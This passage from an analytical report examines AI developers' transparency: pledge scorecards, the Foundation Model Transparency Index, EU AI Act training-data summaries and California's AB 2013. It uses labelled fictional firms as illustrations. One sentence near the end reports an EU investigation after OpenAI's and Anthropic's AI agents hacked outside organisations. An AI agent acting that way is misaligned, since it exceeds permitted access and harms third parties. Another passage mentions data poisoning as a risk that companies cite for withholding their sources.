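| Effects on society, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Fifteen listed forbidden uses, which gives a company some protection when a customer misuses its model. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks, and only five published adversarial test results. The pledge explicitly called for both, and they are the disclosures most likely to embarrass a company. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories how they were keeping the pledge and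 also found less progress on public reporting than on testing and watermarks.

Content provenance had the highest score of any commitment, at 92 per cent, but half the companies had no image or audio models to mark, and the team gave each of them the full four points by default. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment, although Apple, one of the eight, scored zero. Six of the eight help to run the coalition that writes the main technical standard for signed labels, which gave them their own reasons to use it.

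The 32 default points also raise the overall average, which falls from 53 to 50 per cent when they are removed from both the points awarded and the points available.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the team found no adequate public evidence. A company could test its models thoroughly in private, publish nothing and score zero on testing without having broken its promise. The researchers used only what companies had published, not leaks or press reports. They warn that companies often retire documents or bury them several layers deep on their websites.

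Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 companies zero for the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked a partly different group of companies a similar question, and 8 of 13 adequately described their security. Some did so for the first time because the researchers had asked. Many of the earlier zeros were therefore probably given because companies had not described their security, not because they lacked it.

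This defence does not work for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish those reports. If a team that reviewed hundreds of documents could not find a report, an ordinary reader would not find it either. The 64 per cent score for public reporting is therefore the study's best estimate of how often companies kept a promise to disclose. It is approximate because the pledge covered only models above a certain level of power, but the team scored each company's flagship model whether or not it reached that level.

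Companies' own accounts of whether they kept their pledges are no substitute for outside assessment. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments, and cited documents it had published for everyone. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that it covered its AI systems. The team rejected both claims. It praised Anthropic for a web page that listed each commitment beside the action Anthropic had taken. It also recommended that future pledges require a public report after six months.

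### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the Stanford group started in October 2023, consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. "Foundation model" is the group's term for what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model. The questions cover how the company built the model, what it can do and how people use it. The questions do not come from any pledge, so a low score is evidence of secrecy but not of a broken promise.

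Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers the index's first edition, for which researchers searched for public information on ten companies. Meta ranked first with 54 points and Amazon last with 12. The average score was 37.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same questions but asked developers to answer them in writing. Fourteen of the 19 developers approached agreed, and the average score rose to 58. Each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, though AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI gained one.

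Some of the new answers were easy to give, such as several companies' statements that they had used no human labour to create training data. Even so, companies gave an average of nearly 17 new answers each within a few months, which suggests that much of the earlier silence had no strong reason behind it. Three-quarters of the companies took part, whereas only 6.8 per cent of the BioMed Central authors sent the data they had offered. The Index team could offer companies publicity and a ranking against their rivals, while a stranger asking a scientist for data can offer neither.

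According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had all signed the White House pledge, declined. Of the companies that declined, one did not regard itself as an AI developer, one thought this kind of openness unsuitable for a business that sells to other businesses, and one was too busy.

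Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, and the researchers compiled reports on six others. The average score was just under 41. The researchers published the results on 9 December 2025, the same day as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and these are still the latest results.

### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the companies, the questions and the method also changed. Six companies appear in every edition, so comparing only their scores removes the effect of the change in companies, though not of the changes in questions and method.

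| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The six companies lost 11 points on average. Including IBM, Mistral and Writer, which also appear in both 2024 and 2025, reduces the average fall to 6 points, from 55 to 49, because IBM and Writer improved sharply. So between a third and two-thirds of the 17-point fall remains when the same companies are compared. The rest comes from changes in which companies were scored. Five developers that had averaged about 63 dropped out, and the team added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.

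Changes to the questions explain part of the remaining drop in scores. In 2025, the team kept 9 of the 100 questions, altered 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making several stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by saying only that its model generates text. In 2025, it had to list the specific abilities it had trained the model to have. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points.

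Scores also depend on who writes the report. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to compile both in 2025. Reports by the researchers scored only about half as much as reports by companies, partly because a company can reveal things no outsider could find and partly because secretive companies are less likely to write a report. On six questions that anyone could answer from public material, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, but it had also changed its flagship from a model anyone could download to a closed one.

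Still, some companies clearly withdrew information. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but gave no figure in 2025. It had also listed exact numbers of two types of chip, and later wrote only that it used about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40. OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure.

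These changes fit the prediction that claims become vaguer if nobody can check them. But the drift towards secrecy was not universal, as IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72 over the same year. The typical company among the nine lost 6 points, which is a better guide to how companies' behaviour changed than the headline figure of 17, though the 6-point loss also includes the effect of harder questions.

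Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on a newer review of safety practices, which also found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

### What companies disclose about training data

Twenty of the questions asked in 2025 concern training data. Twelve cover how the company obtained the data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover the data's properties, such as size and mix of languages. A typical question asks for the five largest sources of licensed data by volume. The table shows how many points each company earned on the questions about obtaining data and about the data's properties.

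| Company | Obtaining data (of 12) | Properties of data (of 5) | Whole Index (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 | 95 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 46 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 41 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 14 |
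| xAI | 0 | 0 | 14 |

On average, companies earned 31 per cent of the points for disclosing how they obtained training data and 15 per cent for disclosing its properties, the lowest score in the Index. Eight of the 13 companies earned nothing on properties. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although newspapers have reported many licensing deals. None of the 13 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was trained on the test questions.

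Even a perfect score would only partly help Harrow Lane Press, the fictional publisher with 900 novels. The publisher would learn the developer's five largest sources of each kind, but a pirated library that ranked sixth would not appear. The researchers also generally award the point when a contract forbids a company to reveal something, as long as the company explains the obligation clearly. They score what a company writes without access to the data, so a false answer could earn full marks.

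Signing the White House pledge seems to have made no difference to how much companies disclose about their data. Six of the 13 companies had signed it. Leaving out IBM, the other five earned an average of 2.8 of the 12 points for disclosing how they obtain data, compared with 3.1 for the seven that had not signed. This is unsurprising, since the pledge doesn't cover the subject. IBM had also signed Canada's code, which does promise a description of the types of training data. Another signatory, Cohere, declined to take part in the Index in 2024 and 2025, so the Index offers little evidence on whether the Canadian promise works.

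### Why IBM could answer and others did not

IBM earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends largely on each company's choices, since current conditions neither force companies to disclose nor stop them from disclosing a great deal.

The type of customer seems to explain some of the difference in scores. The three companies with the highest scores all sell mainly to other businesses. On questions about how they built their models, the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest. A bank that puts a model into its own product takes on some of the risk if the training data turns out to be stolen, so it has a reason to ask where the data came from. IBM's advertising uses this risk, warning that some rival models learned from pirated data. Economists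 would expect disclosure where buyers care about the facts and distrust companies that stay silent. Amazon is the exception. It focuses on business customers but earned only 2 of the 12 points on how it obtained its data.

IBM also had less to lose from disclosure. It estimated that one of its Granite 3 models had cost about $10 million to build, and Writer put its own cost at $7 million to $8 million. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most. A company that has spent far more on its model risks more by showing rivals how to copy it. IBM's openness is therefore good evidence that disclosure is possible, but weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do the same with as little commercial risk.

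IBM's 95 points also warrant some caution. The researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time in 2025, and IBM copied their format almost everywhere, which made its report easier to mark. Other companies could have done the same. The Stanford centre that hosts the Index has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers say these did not affect the scores, and Google's 41 points do not suggest favouritism.

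### The reasons companies gave

Anthropic gave the same answer to 27 of the 100 questions, saying that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantage. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 questions. Google did the same for 30 and in some cases explained why.

Google's reason for not disclosing its training data was data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a source that a developer will use. Disclosure does create this risk for websites that anybody can edit, particularly if the developer plans to collect them again. The risk is much lower for a licensed archive that only its owner can change, or for the total size of the data or its mix of languages. Google also earned no points on the questions about size and languages, so the risk of poisoning cannot explain everything it withheld.

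Google did not include legal risk among the reasons it gave, but Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors. A company in that position has an obvious motive to withhold its sources and to avoid admitting that legal risk is the reason.

The five Frontier Model Forum members on the scorecard all scored in the middle, with between 31 and 46 points. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. If so, a scorecard can push a company to publish the easy items but not the difficult ones.

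Companies can be even less specific when they report to governments. OpenAI's general reply about its training data fully answered the question on the G7's Hiroshima form. One criterion in the Index is whether a company names its five largest sources by volume, and OpenAI earned only 1 of the 12 points on obtaining data.

### Promises with a document or a date

Average scores can hide individual promises, and some of these are specific enough for anyone to check.

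The companies that signed the White House pledge promised to publish a report for each significant new model. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental. The pledge set no deadline, so Google kept to its wording, but people were already using the model, and a report on risks is most useful before people start using it. The delay was not unusual. Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release.

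Meta published a long technical report on Llama 2 in 2023 and came first in the Index that year. It released no technical report for Llama 4 in 2025, which broke no pledge because Meta had never promised to keep publishing them. It did publish a model card, with figures such as the carbon emissions from training, so it can argue that it kept the White House promise to publish a report. But Meta no longer disclosed the instructions it gave to people who created training data, or the stages in which it trained the model, and its Index score fell from 60 to 31.

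In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators and publishers identify their works and choose whether AI developers could train on them. OpenAI aimed to have it in place by 2025 but missed that date. Harrow Lane could have used such a tool to register its 900 novels for future training, though not to find out whether OpenAI had already used them. The delay mattered to publishers because OpenAI kept training new models in the meantime. The researchers who promised to deposit their mindfulness trial data after 12 months also missed their date, and no one had the power to enforce either commitment.

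## Training-data summaries under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, any developer that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has been legally required to publish a summary of its training data. For the first year, the European Commission could not fine developers that failed to do so. The mandate worked much like a voluntary pledge during that year, so comparing disclosure before and after August 2026 gives some idea of how much possible fines affect it.

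### The duty and its dates

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", on a form that the AI Office provides. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. But the Act also protects trade secrets, and its preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Such a summary can leave out what Harrow Lane Press, the fictional publisher, needs to know, which is whether a developer used any of its 900 novels.

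The Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that developers must use the form, and that the duty also covers free and open-source models.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | The Commission published the form |
| 2 August 2025 | The duty began for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission could investigate and fine |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

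The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Office can also demand documents, test models and order corrections (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Developers must publish the summary by the day the model goes on sale, in a clearly visible place on their website and wherever else they distribute the model. If they keep training the model on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

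### The form, section by section

The form is a six-page document with three sections.

| Part of the form | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Its name, the model, the release date, the kinds of data, the languages, and the size of each kind of data in one of three bands | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names of and links to the large ones | Names of the smaller ones |
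| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data, and of what kind; names of other private datasets if they are already publicly known | Names of licensors |
| 2.3 Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages), dates, types of site, and the main domains | The other domains, and individual works |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on user data, and from which of its services | Amounts |
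| 2.5 and 2.6 Synthetic and other data | Which AI models generated data for training, and a description of anything else | Amounts |
| 3. Data processing | How it respected opt-outs by copyright owners and removed illegal content | Technical details |

The rules on public datasets and scraped websites matter most to Harrow Lane. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion. At about 130,000 tokens per novel, a pirated collection of 200,000 novels would contain about 26 billion tokens, and the developer would not have to name it. The collection would need about 2.3 million novels to cross the threshold.

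The developer must list the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped itself, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This is the most specific disclosure on the form, and a publisher could search the list for its own website or for known pirate sites.

For domains outside the list, the Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site. This disclosure is voluntary, although the summary itself is mandatory. Researchers in the BioMed Central audit received few of the datasets they requested, which suggests that compliance may be low.

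### What the drafters removed

Open Future, a European think tank, and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had proposed a stricter form. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso credits the Commission with adopting their data categories and covering every stage of training, but argues that it removed much of the detail under pressure from industry.

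The earlier proposal called for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets, but the Commission chose three size bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. The top band covers everything above that, and Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that it includes both Hugging Face's small SmolLM3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The proposal also called for much more detail about licensed data, for which the final form requires little more than a ticked box.

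The drafters also changed the rule on domains. Open Future and Mozilla wanted a separate list for each kind of data, with the top 5 per cent or 100,000 domains. The final rule has a higher percentage but calls for one list drawn up "in a representative manner across all modalities", or kinds of data. The Commission did not specify a unit of size, so a developer that scraped 900 text sites and 100 video sites and must list 100 domains could end up listing only video sites if it measures content in gigabytes, or only text sites if it counts words. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* also reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule.

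Warso also objects to the two extra years for older models, because a developer could present a new release as an update to an old model and claim the later deadline. Open Future had argued unsuccessfully for a stricter form, but its prediction that companies would answer general questions with empty phrases proved largely right.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission also published a Code of Practice in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but developers must publish a summary whether or not they sign.

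OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign it.

Signing did not lead to early compliance. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) examined OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's Mistral 3, all released after the duty began. Each company had published a paragraph or less about training data. OpenAI published one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet and data from partners, users, trainers and researchers.

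Warso and a colleague, Paul Keller, suggest that each company was waiting for another to go first. They also suspect that full summaries would show that all the large developers train on much the same material, which is everything they can get. Both explanations are guesses, but the first company to publish a detailed summary does take a risk, because copyright owners could use it in court while having nothing similar from its rivals.

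### How the Dublin audit works

The main evidence on compliance comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, working with Mozilla. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the form down into 242 questions, called metrics, including 54 on the general information, 46 on the scraped websites and 30 on the document itself, such as whether readers can find it. The evaluator scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight.

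The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives questions weights from 1 to 25. In a section with only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a developer that answers just one would earn either 96 or 4 per cent of the points, depending on which it answers.

The lab then gives separate scores for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it). A score of 95 per cent earns an A+, 60 a C+, 50 a C and 40 a D+, and anything below 25 is an F.

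The grades have several weaknesses. The lab assumes that statements are true unless something in the document contradicts them, so a company that lied consistently could earn an A. The researchers set the weights using their own judgement. One person scored each of the first summaries and another checked the result. They recorded no disagreement, but this is a weaker safeguard than the separate scoring that Wang and colleagues used for the White House pledges. The lab also counts optional fields, so a developer can lose points without breaking the law. Mozilla, which had lobbied for a stricter form, supported the work and employs one of the researchers. But the lab publishes its reasons for each lost point, so anyone can check them against the summary.

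### Three graded summaries

The strongest of the first five summaries that the AI Accountability Lab graded covered Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, and the weakest covered Microsoft's Phi-4. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the lab graded later, is more typical of the large developers. The lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) lists all of that summary's grades.

| Transparency score for each part | Apertus | GPT-5.5 | Phi-4 |
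|---|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| General information | 75% | 67% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 50% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 35% | 54% |
| Scraped websites | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 93% | 9% |
| Data processing | 100% | 90% | 52% |
| **Overall transparency** | 92.9% (A) | 67.6% (C+) | 33.3% (D) |
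| **Overall usefulness** | 97.1% (A+) | 47.5% (D+) | 24.5% (F) |

The Swiss team published a PDF that followed the form closely. They filled in every field, marking those that did not apply, and lost a few points for irrelevant detail.

Microsoft's document has a similar layout but leaves out whole sections, including the one on user data. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the file it called a data summary to satisfy the law. Phi-4 also came out before August 2025, so Microsoft had until August 2027 to publish a summary that complied. The F therefore describes the document fairly but doesn't show that Microsoft broke the law.

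OpenAI filled in nearly every field of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) but often avoided the specific question. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages released in dated versions, but did not say which versions it used. It gave categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of a list of domains. The form has only yes and no boxes for licensed data, so OpenAI added a third, labelled "Other", and wrote that its partnerships "may include" access to archives.

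The lab still gave OpenAI 73 per cent for transparency on scraped websites, because the company had answered the other questions in that section. It gave the same section 24 per cent for usefulness, which is closer to Harrow Lane's own assessment.

Even so, OpenAI disclosed more in answering the mandatory form's specific questions than it had voluntarily in its one sentence about GPT-5. It said that it had crawled the web from about 2018 to December 2025, that the text came to more than 10 trillion tokens, and that GPT-5.4 had generated some of the training data. It also said that it may use conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings.

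The lab graded a version last updated on 26 June. The version dated 29 July is still labelled "v1" and does not link to an earlier one, so a reader cannot tell what OpenAI changed.

### Counting the summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched the websites, model pages and technical reports of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found no training-data summaries. They found five elsewhere, counting the doubtful one for Phi-4. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv, a news site that covers the EU, that they were working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not respond.

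By the first week of August, after the European Commission gained its power to fine, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 training-data summaries and thought 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December it had found 80, with 46 missing.

| Date | Found | Missing | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | Unknown |
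| Early August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the share of models that had one did not rise and may have fallen. The December total includes summaries for twelve older Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023, that were not due until August 2027. The lab did not count models as missing a summary if their summaries were not yet due, so including these twelve can only raise the share. Without them, the lab found summaries for 68 of 114 models, or 60 per cent, compared with about 66 per cent in August on the same basis.

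The missing list is probably incomplete too. In August the lab named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi among the Chinese companies that had recently released models without a summary, but none of them appears on either list in December. However, Google publishes one document for a whole family of models and may believe this covers some of the 14 models the lab counts as missing a summary. The Commission allows a shared summary only if its contents would be identical for every model.

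The list of models without summaries also includes four from IBM and two from Writer, and the lab found no summary from either company. IBM and Writer ranked first and second in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so they may have disclosed the same facts elsewhere, but the law requires a specific document published in a specific place.

### Why the count rose

The threat of fines, the arrival of new models and better searching could each explain the rise, and they probably mattered at different times.

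Better searching cannot account for much of the change between January and August. The researchers had looked for summaries from the six leading developers in January, and the replies from Google and OpenAI suggest that there were none to find. Maynard's separate dataset, compiled in mid-2026, covers 11 models from seven developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Searching affects the later counts more, because the lab came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral partly by accident, and some of the summaries it found after August may have been online for months.

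Most of the rise in summaries since August comes from the larger number of models on the lab's two lists, which together grew from 59 to 126. If developers had kept publishing at the August rate of 66 per cent, there would have been about 83 summaries in December, close to the actual 80.

The threat of fines best fits the first period. The duty had existed since August 2025, but the leading developers had published nothing on the form by March 2026. They then began to publish in the months before the Commission could fine them, and OpenAI dated its current GPT-5.5 summary four days before that power began. There is no comparison group to rule out other causes. Companies may have needed a year to work out how to fill in the form, for example, although a small Swiss team had done so by January.

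The Commission can now fine companies for models they released during the first year, but many of those models still lack summaries, so fear of fines does not fully explain companies' behavior. The Anthropic summaries the lab found start with Claude Opus 4.7, and the six missing ones are for versions 4.1 to 4.6. Anthropic seems to have started with new releases without returning to earlier ones. Chinese developers, however, published more summaries after enforcement began. In early August the lab had found only MiniMax's, and by December it had also found six from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

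The December share is close to the 64 per cent that DeVito and colleagues found for trial results on the American register, but those trial results were far more specific than most of the training-data summaries.

### What is wrong with the summaries

Most summaries are hard to find. OpenAI linked its summary from a general help page about the AI Act rather than from its model documentation. Other companies use separate pages that a reader would have to know about. A publisher would have to repeat this search for every developer.

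Many developers named Common Crawl, but most did not specify the version. Each version contains the pages that the archive collected in a particular period, so if developers had specified theirs, Harrow Lane could have searched it for its own website. In August the lab reported that no developer had listed the domains it scraped, although the form explicitly calls for this. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. Some developers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners cannot block them.

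Companies also used noncommittal wording. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them for that model. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which is true of almost any dataset. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.5, giving February 2026 as the date for "some data".

The fictional Pellam Labs would give the same answers if the regulator accepted them. The lab's researchers think most developers are trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. A more charitable reading is that companies gave loose answers because the Commission wrote a loose form. That excuses the general descriptions, but not the list of domains, which developers left out.

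### Why small developers scored highest

By December the lab had graded 64 summaries. Thirteen earned a B+ or better for transparency. These came from public projects such as Apertus and a Polish government model, open-source groups such as OpenLLM France, and smaller companies such as Pleias, Bria AI and Aleph Alpha. None came from a leading American or Chinese company. None of the summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness.

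In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small teams can fill in the form without much strain, rich companies can too. They are right about the work involved, but honest answers carry more legal risk for some developers than for others. Maynard notes that Apertus and SmolLM3 used no data from their own crawlers, no user data and no commercially licensed data, so their developers could truthfully skip the hardest questions. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little. A developer that scraped millions of sites has far more to disclose, and more people might sue after reading it.

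Signing the Code made no visible difference to the grades. Meta, which did not sign, earned a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness on all three of its summaries, the same grades as most of Anthropic's summaries. xAI, which did not sign the transparency chapter, scored slightly better than Anthropic for usefulness.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal letters on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began. It titled them "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

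Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies to ask how they complied with EU copyright rules, and separately questioned some of the most advanced developers about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the copyright letters went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

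If that was the rule for choosing recipients, a company that had filed a vague summary and answered its emails had less reason to expect a letter than one that had filed nothing. The AI Office would then have started by penalising companies that did not file or reply, and Pellam would still do best by filing a vague summary. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the office is also investigating whether summaries comply, but the office has not published any findings.

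AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission did not name the companies and described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Companies must answer a formal request. If they do not, the Commission can send a second one and then fine them for failing to reply, before it decides anything about the summary itself.

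These first steps were much quicker than the FDA's action on late trial results, but the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, is a closer precedent. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission opened proceedings against several platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. As of early December 2026, no fine over a training-data summary was publicly known.

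The office also has other urgent work. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. That month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recorded criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few staff.

Even a well-staffed office would check only some of the five things that can go wrong with a disclosure. It may check that a developer filled in the form correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether the developer used particular works. American food inspectors are similarly limited when they read a label without testing the food.

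The lab's *Recommendations* include an easier improvement, in which the AI Office would host every summary on one public website with an online form. The EU has no register of AI models like the American one for drug trials, so the best available count of missing summaries depends on a few researchers in Dublin noticing when a company releases a model.

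## California's training-data disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data on their own websites, but it does not name an enforcer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all posted something by the end of that month. None of the four had yet published the EU's compulsory form, although the potential fines for failing to do so are much larger. The most likely explanation is that California's law is easier to satisfy, since it has no standard form and does not define how much detail a summary needs.

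### Twelve items and three exemptions

The law covers paid and free systems that developers have released to Californians since 1 January 2022. Developers must post the summary before releasing a new system or substantially updating an old one. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 items that the summary must cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
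2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of customers without identifying anyone
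9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to fly aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. It does not exempt small companies or developers of open models. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system also counts as a developer, but none of the law's 12 disclosure items requires it to name the base model.

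### From "a description" to "a high-level summary"

According to Shen and colleagues, the bill began in January 2024 as a consumer-protection measure. An Assembly committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data had gone into a product. Early revisions widened the bill to cover personal information and changes developers had made to their datasets.

Industry groups objected that the bill was loosely worded, technically difficult to comply with and a threat to trade secrets. Lawmakers responded by changing the required disclosure from "a description" to "a high-level summary". They later let developers give ranges instead of exact numbers, added exemptions and limited the law to generative AI.

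The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because employers might use AI to assess staff and job applicants. Many tools that score applicants do not generate text or images, so the last of those changes probably excluded them from the law. The softer wording also hurt Harrow Lane Press, the fictional publisher, because a developer describing a dataset might name the collections of books in it, whereas one writing a high-level summary can just write "books".

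### Who can enforce the law

The law would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that lets the Attorney General sue businesses for unlawful practices. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If the fictional Pellam Labs omitted all 12 items and the court counted each as a violation, Pellam would pay at most $30,000. Full disclosure would cost it a net $23 million. Penalties would reach that sum only with at least 9,200 violations, so the court would have to count something like each Californian customer separately.

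Private plaintiffs can also sue, but only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose, Shen and colleagues explain. Harrow Lane would have to show that it lost money by not being told, since harm from a developer copying its novels would not be enough. Even then it could win only a court order or the return of money, not penalties, and it has never paid the developer anything. A copyright suit would offer it far more than these remedies.

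California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, according to Popular AI, but the law does not require any official to read the disclosures. Developers post them on their own websites in any format they choose, so anyone calculating a compliance rate would first have to work out which companies the law covers. Shen and colleagues note that California's earlier privacy disclosures, which also had no standard format, were described as "functionally useless".

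### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted

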